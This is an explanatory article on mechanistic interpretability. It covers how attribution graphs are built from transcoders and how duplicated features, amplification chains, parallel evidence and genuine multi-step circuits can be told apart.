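# Redundant copies of one feature or a real multi-step circuit: how to tell them apart in attribution graphs

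## Dictionary features, transcoders and attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, which are patterns that a separately trained "sparse dictionary" extracts from the model's internal activity. Its arrows show how each active feature affects later features and the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, use these graphs to form hypotheses about what information the model had, in what order it derived it, and which parts of it affected the answer.

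Suppose the graph for a prompt about Copenhagen shows six nodes in successive layers, with a strong arrow from each to the next, and all six features fire on mentions of Copenhagen. The graph alone doesn't show whether the model took six steps, each computing something the previous one lacked, or took one step, registering that the city is Copenhagen, which the dictionary then describes at six depths. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the paper from the AI company Anthropic that set out the current method, reports a path of length seven that consists entirely of Copenhagen features. Other chains look much more like real steps. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that when Google's small open model Gemma 2 (2B) completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas come first and features that promote the word "Austin" follow.

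Choosing between the two readings requires knowing what a node and an arrow are, and both come out of a fairly long construction.

### The residual stream, MLP layers and neurons

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for every token position. Each layer reads that vector and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ in two parts, leaving out normalisation:

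h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The running sum h is the residual stream. Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, called the attention pattern, and copies in a weighted mix of what those positions hold. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to map it into a much wider space, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. Each coordinate of the wide space is a neuron.

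Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's initial embedding plus everything that attention and MLPs have written so far. A layer-20 component can therefore read what layer 3 wrote directly. Because the architecture does not require the layers in between to rewrite a fact, a graph that shows the same fact at each of them needs an explanation.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to use as units for describing such a computation. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, two features stored in one dimension. One feature can make the stored value positive and the other can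 make it negative. If both are rare, they almost never occur together, and the sign shows which one is present. A readout that sets negative values to zero (a ReLU) then recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A concept can thus have a usable direction without having its own neuron. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that perpendicular feature directions also produce them if those directions are not aligned with the neuron axes.

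### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse dictionary is an auxiliary network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, which describes an open-source library for building attribution graphs, cover all the common variants with one pair of equations:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is a vector of d numbers from the model, z is a list of n feature activations, and ŷ approximates a target vector y. The dictionary is wide, with n often 32 times d or more. Each feature has a row of W_enc, which is the direction it reads. The dot product of that row with h, plus a bias, is the feature's pre-activation. The function f turns pre-activations into activations that are never negative and mostly zero. For example, JumpReLU zeroes everything below a learned threshold, and Top-k keeps only the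 k largest values. Each feature also has a column of W_dec, which is the direction it writes. The reconstruction ŷ adds up the columns of the active features, each scaled by its activation.

In the standard version, training minimises the squared error between y and ŷ plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which keeps most features inactive. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, had 30 million features, of which 235 were active. Neither term of the loss measures whether one feature corresponds to one variable, a quantity the model itself computes and uses. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct well with few active features and still spread one variable over several features.

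Feature labels are a separate source of error. Researchers label a feature by reading the text on which it fires most strongly and the output tokens it promotes, and the label is often less specific than the feature. Ameisen and colleagues describe mistaking a feature that represents "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" for one that represents "the sum ends in 5". The first feature feeds the second in the model's addition circuit, so the wrong label would make two successive steps look like one repeated variable.

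When the target y is the same activation as the input h, the dictionary is a sparse autoencoder. It identifies the features present at one place in the model but doesn't describe the computation between places. A signal going from features before an MLP to features after it still passes through the MLP's nonlinearity, where the effect of one feature depends on which others are active. A transcoder avoids this by taking the MLP's input as h and the MLP's output as y. It replaces the MLP, and the only remaining nonlinearity is the on-off behaviour of its own features.

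A per-layer transcoder does this for one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer in the same way, but its features can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder for each destination. The reconstruction at layer ℓ collects contributions from every layer up to it:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) z(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ)

If the MLPs at layers 5, 6 and 7 each add to the Copenhagen signal, per-layer transcoders need three features to represent it, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent it with one. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trace part of the size and redundancy of attribution graphs to similar features that emerge in several layers and appear as duplicate nodes. The number of Copenhagen nodes therefore depends partly on which dictionary the researcher chose.

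Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train, since a 20-layer model needs 210 decoder matrices instead of 20. Ameisen and colleagues put the training time for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at roughly 3,844 H100 hours. Training is now practical for smaller models. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100s. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones even at equal parameter counts, though not dramatically. Both types remain in use.

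In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 public transcoders for features whose reading and writing directions both align with the same neuron. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these "neuron features" make up 6 to 37 per cent of the dictionary, depending on model size, but 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activations. Neurons mix concepts more than transcoder features do at moderate activation, but are about as easy to interpret when they activate most strongly. At least for neuron features, a node in the graph has an identifiable counterpart in the model's own weights. Two nodes that match different neurons are separate parts of the model, although they may still carry the same variable.

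### Building the graph

Putting transcoder reconstructions in place of all the MLPs gives a replacement model. Left to run by itself it is a rough copy: the best one that Ameisen and colleagues built for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. (They had picked prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, which removes the easy cases.)

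The method therefore adds corrections specific to each prompt. It runs the original model once on the prompt, records the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and holds both fixed. It also adds back the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction at every token position and layer. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt.

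The graph represents this corrected model with four kinds of node. Each feature node represents one feature active at one token position. Embedding nodes represent the prompt's tokens, output nodes represent the most likely next tokens, and error nodes represent the corrections. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nothing in the dictionary accounts for their contents.

With attention and normalisation fixed, everything between one feature's output and another's input is linear, and the weight of an edge from source s to target t is a simple product:

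A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The first factor is the source's activation on this prompt. The second, the virtual weight, measures how much of what the source writes arrives along the direction the target reads. It sums over every linear route between them, both directly along the residual stream and through attention heads that carry the vector to another position. For a cross-layer feature, it also sums the writes at all layers before the target's. If both features are at the same position and no attention head contributes, the virtual weight is the dot product of the direction the source writes and the direction the target reads. Routes through other features are excluded from this edge because those features are nodes with their own edges.

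A target's pre-activation is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose one source has activation 4 and virtual weight 0.5, another has activation 3 and virtual weight −0.2, and an error node contributes 0.3. The edges are 2, −0.6 and 0.3, so the pre-activation is 1.7. If the threshold is 1, the feature fires at 1.7. The sum is exact, but it only concerns overlap between directions. A feature that writes the Copenhagen direction will have a strong edge to any later feature that reads it, whether the later feature writes "Denmark" or writes "Copenhagen" again.

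Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why the model attended to the source position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but omits the step that matched the two occurrences of "Aunt" and directed attention there. Such steps produce no nodes, so a short path in the graph can hide a longer computation.

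### Influence and pruning

An unpruned graph is unreadable. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the part that matters, Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output over all paths, direct and indirect. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the incoming edges of each node so that they sum to one. Call the resulting matrix A. Its entries give influence over one edge, those of A² over paths of two edges, those of A³ over paths of three, and the total is

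B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A node's influence score is its entry in B for the output token, averaged by probability if there are several output tokens.

A small invented graph shows how influence is calculated. Token T feeds two features, P and Q, P also feeds Q, and both features feed the output. The output receives +3 from Q and −1 from P. Dividing the absolute values by their sum gives shares of 0.75 for Q and 0.25 for P. Q receives 2 from P and 2 from T, so each has a share of 0.5, and all of P's input comes from T. Q's influence on the output is 0.75. P's influence is 0.25 directly plus 0.5 × 0.75 through Q, or 0.625. T's influence is 1 because every path to the output starts there. P ranks high even though its direct edge suppresses the answer, because the score ignores sign.

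If error nodes were present, they would take some of T's share, which gives a measure of how much of the computation the features capture. The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the fraction of the inputs to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. On one prompt from patent text, Ameisen and colleagues report completeness of 0.80 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Errors can enter at more places on longer paths, which probably explains much of that difference. Draye and colleagues now report about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 (1B). Averages hide bad cases, however. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled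 spelling, nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, and nobody could trace the refusal back to its source.

Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps those at the top until their cumulative share reaches a threshold, by default 80 per cent. A second pass does the same for edges, scoring each by its normalised weight times the influence of the node it points to, with a threshold of 98 per cent in the original work and 95 in an example that Hanna and colleagues give. Typically the number of nodes falls about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold, while the explained share of the behaviour drops by some 20 per cent. What remains can still run to hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers usually go on to group similar nodes by hand into "supernodes". The choice of threshold makes a large difference, as Ameisen and colleagues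 show for a prompt that asks for an acronym (completeness here counts pruned nodes as errors):

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The scoring rule treats repeated features differently depending on how they are connected. If six features send the same signal in parallel to one node, each gets a sixth of the credit, and pruning may remove several of them even though together they supply the whole input. If the six form a chain in which each is the only input to the next, each keeps the full score. A high influence score therefore doesn't show that a node does separate work. It does predict causal weight reasonably well. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and the change in the second when they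 set the first to zero.

### A hypothesis about the model

The local replacement model matches the original on its prompt by construction, because the error nodes add back whatever the features miss, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. The six Copenhagen nodes could therefore describe the replacement model accurately and still be wrong about the language model.

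The graphs are also limited in scope. Lindsey and colleagues call them "execution traces", meaning that they record how a model added 57 and 39, not how it adds in general. Addition also shows that a dictionary can change how a computation is described. Other work found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, while transcoder graphs of the same task show lookup features for particular combinations of digits. Both accounts can predict the same answers, but they divide the work into different parts, so counting nodes in the graph would count the parts in the dictionary's description.

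For these reasons researchers treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and test them by changing activations in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical), but differed in detail, with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancy then grew from layer to layer, so the two models can be expected to agree less by the end of a chain of six nodes in six successive layers.

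## Four structures that look alike in an attribution graph

Whether connected nodes are repeats or steps depends on their arrangement and their content. Two features may be in series, where the later one depends on the earlier one, or in parallel, where both act on a third node without affecting each other. In either arrangement, they may carry the same variable or different ones, which gives four structures.

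| | Same variable | Different variables |
|---|---|---|
| In parallel | Split copies | Parallel evidence |
| In series | Amplification chain | Sequence of steps |

Only a sequence of steps is a multi-step circuit, because it is the only one of the four structures in which a feature computes something new from another feature's result. Parallel evidence is a real circuit, since each feature supplies information that the others lack, but it has no intermediate result. Split copies and amplification chains each involve a single variable, no matter how many nodes represent it in the graph.

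All four turn up in published graphs. The Copenhagen features form an amplification chain. Ameisen and colleagues show split copies in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. The same model combines parallel evidence when it names Michael Jordan's sport. One path, from the words "plays" and "sport", promotes sports in general, while another, from Jordan's name, promotes basketball. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of steps, tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

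### What counts as the same variable

Arrangement is easier to determine. Two features are in series if the later one's activation depends on what the earlier one writes, and in parallel if neither depends on the other. Features in the same layer are always in parallel, because they all read the residual stream before that layer's MLP adds to it. Features in different layers can be in series or in parallel.

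Two features have the same content if they carry the same variable over a chosen set of prompts. This means that their activations rise and fall together, and that later features respond in the same way to both features' outputs, though possibly with different strength.

Both conditions are necessary. Texas has one capital, so a feature for "the state is Texas" and a feature for "the capital is Austin" could be perfectly correlated over a set of questions about capitals. They are still different variables, because answering a question about the governor requires knowing the state but not the capital. Features can also push a shared target in the same direction without being copies. In a medical prompt that Lindsey and colleagues gave to Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for pregnancy, high blood pressure, headache and abnormal liver tests all feed features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication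 of pregnancy. Their effects all have the same direction, though pregnancy has the strongest. But a patient can have a headache without being pregnant, so the inputs are separate pieces of evidence.

You can't tell from a graph for one prompt whether the content is the same, because each activation in it is a single number, which doesn't show how the activation varies across prompts.

### Four tiny networks

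The examples below are small networks with known weights, each ending in a target feature T. Let u, v and w be perpendicular unit vectors, and let every feature have zero bias and a zero threshold, so a positive pre-activation equals the activation. As in the previous section, an edge is the source's activation times the dot product of what the source writes and what the target reads.

In an example of split copies, three features with activations 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 all write u, and T reads u. Since u · u = 1, each feature's edge to T equals its activation, and T's input is their sum, 1.0.

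In an example of an amplification chain, feature F has activation 1.0 and writes u to the residual stream. A later feature G reads u, so its activation is also 1.0, and it writes 0.5u. The edge from F to G is 1.0 and the edge from G to T is 0.5. F's output remains in the residual stream, so F also has a direct edge of 1.0 to T, and T's total input is 1.5.

In the parallel-evidence network, F responds to one token with activation 0.6 and writes u, while G responds to another token with activation 0.4 and writes v. T reads u + v. The edge from F to T is 0.6 × u · (u + v) = 0.6, and the edge from G to T is 0.4 × v · (u + v) = 0.4.

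In a sequence of steps, F again has activation 1.0 and writes u. G reads u and writes w, the only direction T reads. The edges from F to G and from G to T are both 1.0. F has no edge to T because u · w = 0.

| Structure | Edges between features | Edges into T | T's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split copies | none | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Amplification chain | F to G: 1.0 | F: 1.0; G: 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Parallel evidence | none | F: 0.6; G: 0.4 | 1.0 |
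| Sequence of steps | F to G: 1.0 | G: 1.0 | 1.0 |

All four structures consist of connected nodes with positive edges. In both split copies and parallel evidence, several arrows meet at T, and the sizes of the arrows don't distinguish the two. They differ in the directions their features write and in the tokens that activate those features. A researcher can look up both, but not from the arrows into T alone.

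The two series networks differ in one visible respect, the direct arrow from F to T. Its absence is a useful hint of a real step, although pruning can also remove it from an amplification chain. Its presence is little evidence either way, because a graph with a genuine step can also contain a shortcut that adds a direct arrow, as Lindsey and colleagues found in the Dallas example. F has an influence score of 1 in both networks, so the score can't distinguish them. Setting G to zero would distinguish them here, since T would lose a third of its input in one network and all of it in the other, but that requires an experiment as well as the graph.

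Real graphs mix these structures. In the Dallas graph, the Texas features and a group of features that promote saying a capital both feed the features that promote "Austin", so the sequence ends in parallel evidence. Each of those groups also contains several similar features. The classification therefore applies to particular nodes and a particular target, not to a whole graph.

One node can play two roles at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Lindsey and colleagues found features for "4 + 5" that push directly towards the output "9". Because the context indicates that more arithmetic follows, the same features also activate later ones that use 9 as an intermediate result.

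### Does a step write to a different subspace?

One proposed test for telling the series structures apart is whether features write to the same subspace (set of directions) they read. An amplifier does, while a step writes to a different one. For a single feature, the test measures the cosine between its reading and writing directions. In the tiny networks, G has a cosine of 1 in the amplification chain and 0 in the sequence of steps. The test needs only the dictionary's weights, so it takes almost no compute. It doesn't apply to parallel structures, where the features don't read each other.

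The toy example uses perpendicular directions for convenience, but related concepts tend to have similar directions. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, measured the corresponding cosines for the neurons of 12 language models. They give the example of a neuron that reads Ireland and writes Dublin. Judging by its weights, such a neuron resembles one that strengthens what it reads, even though the concept has changed. Steps like this matter in factual recall.

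Clean cases are also rare in the measurements. Most neurons in the early-middle layers write in a direction somewhat similar to one they read, but the cosine similarity between the two is almost never close to 1. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that these neurons add new, related information to what was already there. To classify the neurons, they had to choose a cutoff, and they chose a cosine of 0.5, which they describe as permissive. By that cutoff, a quarter of the neurons in Llama 3.2 (3B) write along a direction they read, as do about half of those in layers 7 to 11.

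No cutoff is enough, because whether G amplifies F or adds a step depends on which later feature reads its output. Suppose F writes u, the direction for Ireland, at strength 1.0, and G reads u and writes 0.6u + 0.8w. G's cosine is 0.6, so the cutoff classifies it as an amplifier. That is correct for a later feature that reads only u, which receives 1.0 from F and 0.6 from G. But a later feature that reads only w receives nothing from F and 0.8 from G, so for that target G is a step. A third feature that reads the whole Dublin direction, 0.6u + 0.8w, receives 0.6 from F and 1.0 from G. The arrows then look the same as in an amplification chain, even though this target needs the w component, which only G supplies. The criterion works better when applied only to the part of G's output that a given target uses, but even then an overlap of 0.6 between two directions doesn't show whether the target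 treats them as one variable.

A cosine near zero can mislead in the other direction. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but if a concept's direction is (1, 1), both partly express it, since each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons that detect a single concept by reading along two nearly perpendicular directions. One, in the model OLMo-7B, fires most strongly after "Oh" where "well" is a natural next word, and both of its readings indicate that "well" is expected next. A feature that read along one of two such directions and wrote along the other would pass the test for a step even though it carried the same concept throughout.

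The criterion also doesn't cover negative cosines. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) compares what each neuron reads, averaged over real inputs, with what it writes, in models of up to 405 million parameters trained for the study. In the largest models, 83 per cent of neurons wrote at more than 90 degrees to the direction they read, compared with half before training. Such a neuron dampens the signal that activated it. If G in the amplification chain wrote −0.5u instead of 0.5u, its edge to T would be −0.5 and T's input would be 0.5, less than the 1.0 that F supplies alone. This would still be a series arrangement with one variable, but G would reduce T's input instead of amplifying it.

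The two studies disagree on how common this is. Gerstner and Schütze found mostly positive cosines in the early-middle layers and negative ones only towards the end. The most likely reason is that the studies looked at different types of neuron. Oh and colleagues worked mainly with an older design that has one set of input weights, while Gerstner and Schütze worked with the gated design, which has two. Oh and colleagues leave open whether a transcoder's features inherit the sign of the neurons they replace, so for now neither result transfers directly to the nodes of an attribution graph.

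### Hard cases for "the same variable"

Whether features are copies also depends on the set of prompts. The three "Digital" features are interchangeable in the acronym prompt because they matter there only for the word's first letter, D. They would behave differently on a text where capitalisation or topic matters. Similarly, Ameisen and colleagues included in their Michael Jordan group a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. It is legitimate to call such features split copies on one prompt, as long as the label is checked before it is applied to others.

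Addition is harder to classify, because several features can each describe part of one number. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit. Features for a 6 and a 9 at the end of the operands lead to one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and then to "the sum ends in 5". Another path estimates the sum, going from "about 36 plus about 60" to "the sum is near 92". The paths meet in features for a sum that ends in 95. Neither the last digit of a sum nor its approximate size determines the other, so they are different variables and the two paths are parallel evidence.

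Ameisen and colleagues checked that the paths are separate by suppressing their inputs. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, though the same logic predicts 92. The paths are therefore separate, but the digit arithmetic is only approximate.

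Geometric studies of other models support the split. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that GPT-J represents the size of numbers below 100 roughly along a line, along with periodic components that suit the units digit. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a more elaborate scheme in Llama 3.1 (8B), which places a number on several circles at once, one for each of its remainders on division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. For example, 17 sits at 1, 2, 7 and 17 on these circles. Separate groups of neurons then do the addition for each circle in parallel.

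These circles are partly redundant. A number's remainder when divided by 10 determines its remainders when divided by 2 and 5, so in principle the smaller circles add no information. Goodfire, an interpretability company, suggests that they compensate for imprecision, because 16, 17 and 18 lie close together on the circle for 100 and knowing whether the number is odd helps separate them. By the definition above, the circles represent different variables, since 15 and 17 have the same parity but different last digits. A researcher who groups features only by the information they contain might merge them and lose part of the mechanism.

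The same model also provides a clear sequence of steps. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that, when asked which month comes six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 in ordinary base-10 arithmetic and then maps 14 to February. It could in principle add on a circle of twelve months instead, but the circles it uses have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 12. They also found that the same 28 neurons in layer 18 do the addition in every task they studied. Because 14 isn't a month, the intermediate result can't be mistaken for a repetition of the question or the answer.

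### Why detecting "the sum is 5" takes an intermediate stage

In all these cases, the evidence for an intermediate stage comes from measurement. For one type of computation, a short proof shows that an intermediate stage must exist. The proof relies on a restriction that Ameisen and colleagues call the parallelogram constraint. An example is a feature meant to fire when two numbers add up to 5, in a model whose earlier features represent only the numbers themselves. The proof has three premises.

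1. The feature fires when a single number, its pre-activation, exceeds a threshold t.
2. The pre-activation is a linear reading of the residual stream plus a constant.
3. The stream holds the two operands separately. Its content is a vector that depends only on the first operand, plus a vector that depends only on the second, plus a part that is the same for every problem.

Together, the second and third premises mean that the pre-activation for operands x and y has the form

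f(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c

where a and b can be any functions at all. Now take two problems on which the feature should fire, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, and swap their second operands to get 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. Each pair of problems contains the same four operands in the same places, so

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = a(1) + a(2) + b(3) + b(4) + 2c = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

By the first premise, both terms on the left must exceed t, so their sum exceeds 2t. The two terms on the right have the same sum, so at least one of them exceeds t as well. The feature must then fire on 1 + 3 or on 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. No choice of weights avoids this. (On a grid of operands, the four problems are the corners of a parallelogram, which gives the constraint its name.)

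A feature can still recognise one particular pair. If a(1) = 1, b(4) = 1, a and b are zero for all other numbers, and c = −1.5, the pre-activation is 0.5 for 1 + 4, −0.5 if only one operand matches and −1.5 if neither does. With a threshold of zero, the feature activates only for 1 + 4. Six such features, for 0 + 5, 1 + 4 and so on up to 5 + 0, can all write to the same direction, and a later feature that reads this direction detects "the sum is 5". These are lookup features, comparable to entries in a memorised addition table. The "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a lookup feature. Across many addition problems, Ameisen and colleagues found that features promoting a number that ends in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and other pairs whose sum ends in 5.

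Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup feature is also active outside written sums, in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where volume 36 appeared in 1995. The publication year is the sum of the volume number, which ends in 6, and the year before the first volume, which ends in 9, so the model has to predict a year that ends in 5. This makes it more plausible that the lookup is a reusable part of the computation rather than a pattern peculiar to one prompt.

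The proof establishes that some intermediate stage exists, but not what it contains. Three features for rough size would also work. Let s be the sum, and let the features have activations s − 4, s − 5 and s − 6 when these are positive, and 0 otherwise. If they write along u with weights 1, −2 and 1, the total along u is 1 when s is 5 and 0 for every other whole number. Finding lookup features in a graph is therefore evidence about which solution the dictionary describes.

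It is also of little use for most language prompts. A feature for "Austin" could read "Dallas" and "capital" directly and fire only when both are present, just as the lookup feature for 1 + 4 fires on one pair. It could also fire for Houston in place of Dallas, since a(x) can have the same value for both cities. The proof doesn't require an intermediate Texas stage, so evidence for one has to come from experiments.

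Even for addition, the premises can fail in a real model. The argument compares four prompts, but an attribution graph holds attention and normalisation fixed at their values on one prompt. If the operands change how much attention copies from each position, their contributions are no longer separate and the third premise fails. Normalisation divides the stream by a number that may differ between the four prompts. This is harmless if the feature fires on any positive reading, because the division doesn't change the sign, but it can matter if the feature has a bias or a non-zero threshold.

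Gated neurons, which both the Llama and Gemma models use, are a more serious exception. As Gerstner and Schütze explain, such a neuron takes two linear readings of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. Suppose one reading is s − 4.5 and the other is 5.5 − s. For whole-number sums, their product is positive only at s = 5. The nonlinear function alters the values but not their signs, so a single neuron can mark the sum 5 with a positive activation, something the proof rules out for a feature with one reading. (The neuron isn't silent on other sums. It has negative activations there and subtracts its output direction.)

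Each transcoder feature has one reading direction, whichever model the transcoder imitates. This includes features that closely match a single neuron with two reading directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare such a feature's reading direction with the sum or difference of the neuron's two. In a graph of a gated model, lookup features could therefore be intermediate stages that are necessary for the dictionary but not for the model.

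Results from individual neurons partly answer this worry. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 (8B) without a dictionary, using 10,000 problems with operands from 0 to 99. It found a neuron in layer 21 that tracks the last digit of the sum and another in layer 28 that tracks the tens digit, so features for these properties are not artifacts of the transcoder. The answer is only partial because both neurons represent the result, which a gated model might reach without a lookup table.

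## How a dictionary divides one concept among several features in the same layer

Apart from lookup features, a dictionary can contain surplus features for a simpler reason, which has nothing to do with addition. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few or weakly active features, and the cheapest way to get it is often to represent one concept with several features in the same layer. (Concepts also recur across layers, but for different reasons.)

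Most of these solutions add nodes to attribution graphs. One of them, absorption, can remove a node that represents a real step.

### Splitting a broad feature into narrower ones

Suppose a model that is about to write "during" represents that prediction along a direction p, plus a smaller component that depends on the context. The full vector is p + 0.5a in a history text and p + 0.5b in a medical one, where p, a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. If the two contexts are equally common, a single feature leaves an average squared error of at least 0.125, a tenth of the vector's squared length. Two narrow features, one along each full vector, reconstruct both exactly, with only one active at a time and an activation of 1.12. A general feature for p with separate features for a and b, which a person might prefer, is just as exact, but every input then has two active features and a summed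 activation of 1.5, so training favours the narrow features once the dictionary has room for them.

Ameisen and colleagues tested for this kind of feature splitting with the same word. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and searched for a feature active on all twelve, as a genuine "say 'during'" feature would be. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features appeared to become less general as the dictionary grew. The test covers only one word and doesn't show whether the model itself distinguishes the contexts. Settling that would require comparing several dictionaries. A smaller dictionary might give broader features, but it would capture less of the computation.

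*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies feature splitting with a spelling task, where the correct answer is always known. The researchers gave Gemma 2 (2B) prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded its activations at the word. In one sparse autoencoder with 16,000 features, they found one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case l and another for tokens that start with a capital L. To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the single feature that best predicts the letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted an extra feature as part of a split if it raised the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) by more than 0.03. Splits were more frequent in sparser dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues don't consider them a serious problem, because the separate features are easy to identify.

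The pieces can be hard to find by other means, however. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, give an exact model of a split, in which several narrow features write the same direction as a broad one and divide its inputs among themselves. They measure how similarly two features activate by

E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] E[h₂²])

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations and E is the average over inputs. A narrow feature that accounts for a share s of the broad feature's total squared activation has a similarity of √s to it, so each of four equal pieces scores 0.5. Between any two pieces, the similarity is 0, because they are never active together, although their writing directions have a cosine of 1. The opposite case exists too: two features can always fire together and write perpendicular directions. Neither measure can therefore replace the other.

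When the pieces divide the inputs cleanly, at most one is active at any token position, and the graph for a single prompt may show no sign of the split. A researcher can then see it only by comparing graphs for different prompts, where different nodes play the same role. Several pieces appear in one graph when their conditions overlap, as with the three "Digital" features in the acronym prompt, or when the concept occurs at several positions. Only pieces that are active together can be split copies in that graph.

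Most of the evidence on splitting comes from sparse autoencoders, but Shabalin and Piotrowski checked transcoders, whose neuron features have known counterparts in the model. In a Gemma 3 (4B) transcoder with 262,000 features, matched neurons have a median of two features each and a mean of 2.5. These counts overstate the duplication, because a gated neuron's activation can be negative and a transcoder feature's can't. The transcoder therefore needs one feature for each sign, and the two write in opposite directions. Only the occasional extra copy is redundant. Each feature also fires about a third as often as its neuron, so it covers only some of the contexts in which the neuron is active.

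Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders of increasing width on one layer of the same model. The share of neurons with at least one matching feature rose from 78 per cent at 32,000 features to 93 per cent at 256,000, then levelled off. In the transcoder with a million features, only about 11,500 of them matched a neuron. It is less clear what the rest represent, but some respond to very specific patterns. For 76 per cent of 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder feature contained the phrase. This almost never happened for individual neurons.

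### Absorption

After a clean split, every instance of the concept still activates a feature with a suitable label. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs where it should, and a more specific feature carries its signal instead.

Let p be a general direction, such as "starts with S", and c a specific one, such as "is the word 'short'", where p and c are perpendicular and have length 1. Since "short" always starts with S, c never occurs without p, and the possible inputs are p and p + c. One dictionary has a feature for each direction. Another keeps the general feature but merges both directions into the specific one, which writes (p + c)/√2. In this second dictionary, the general feature reads along p − c, which has a dot product of 1 with p and 0 with p + c, so the feature does not activate on "short".

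| | Separate features | Merged feature |
|---|---|---|
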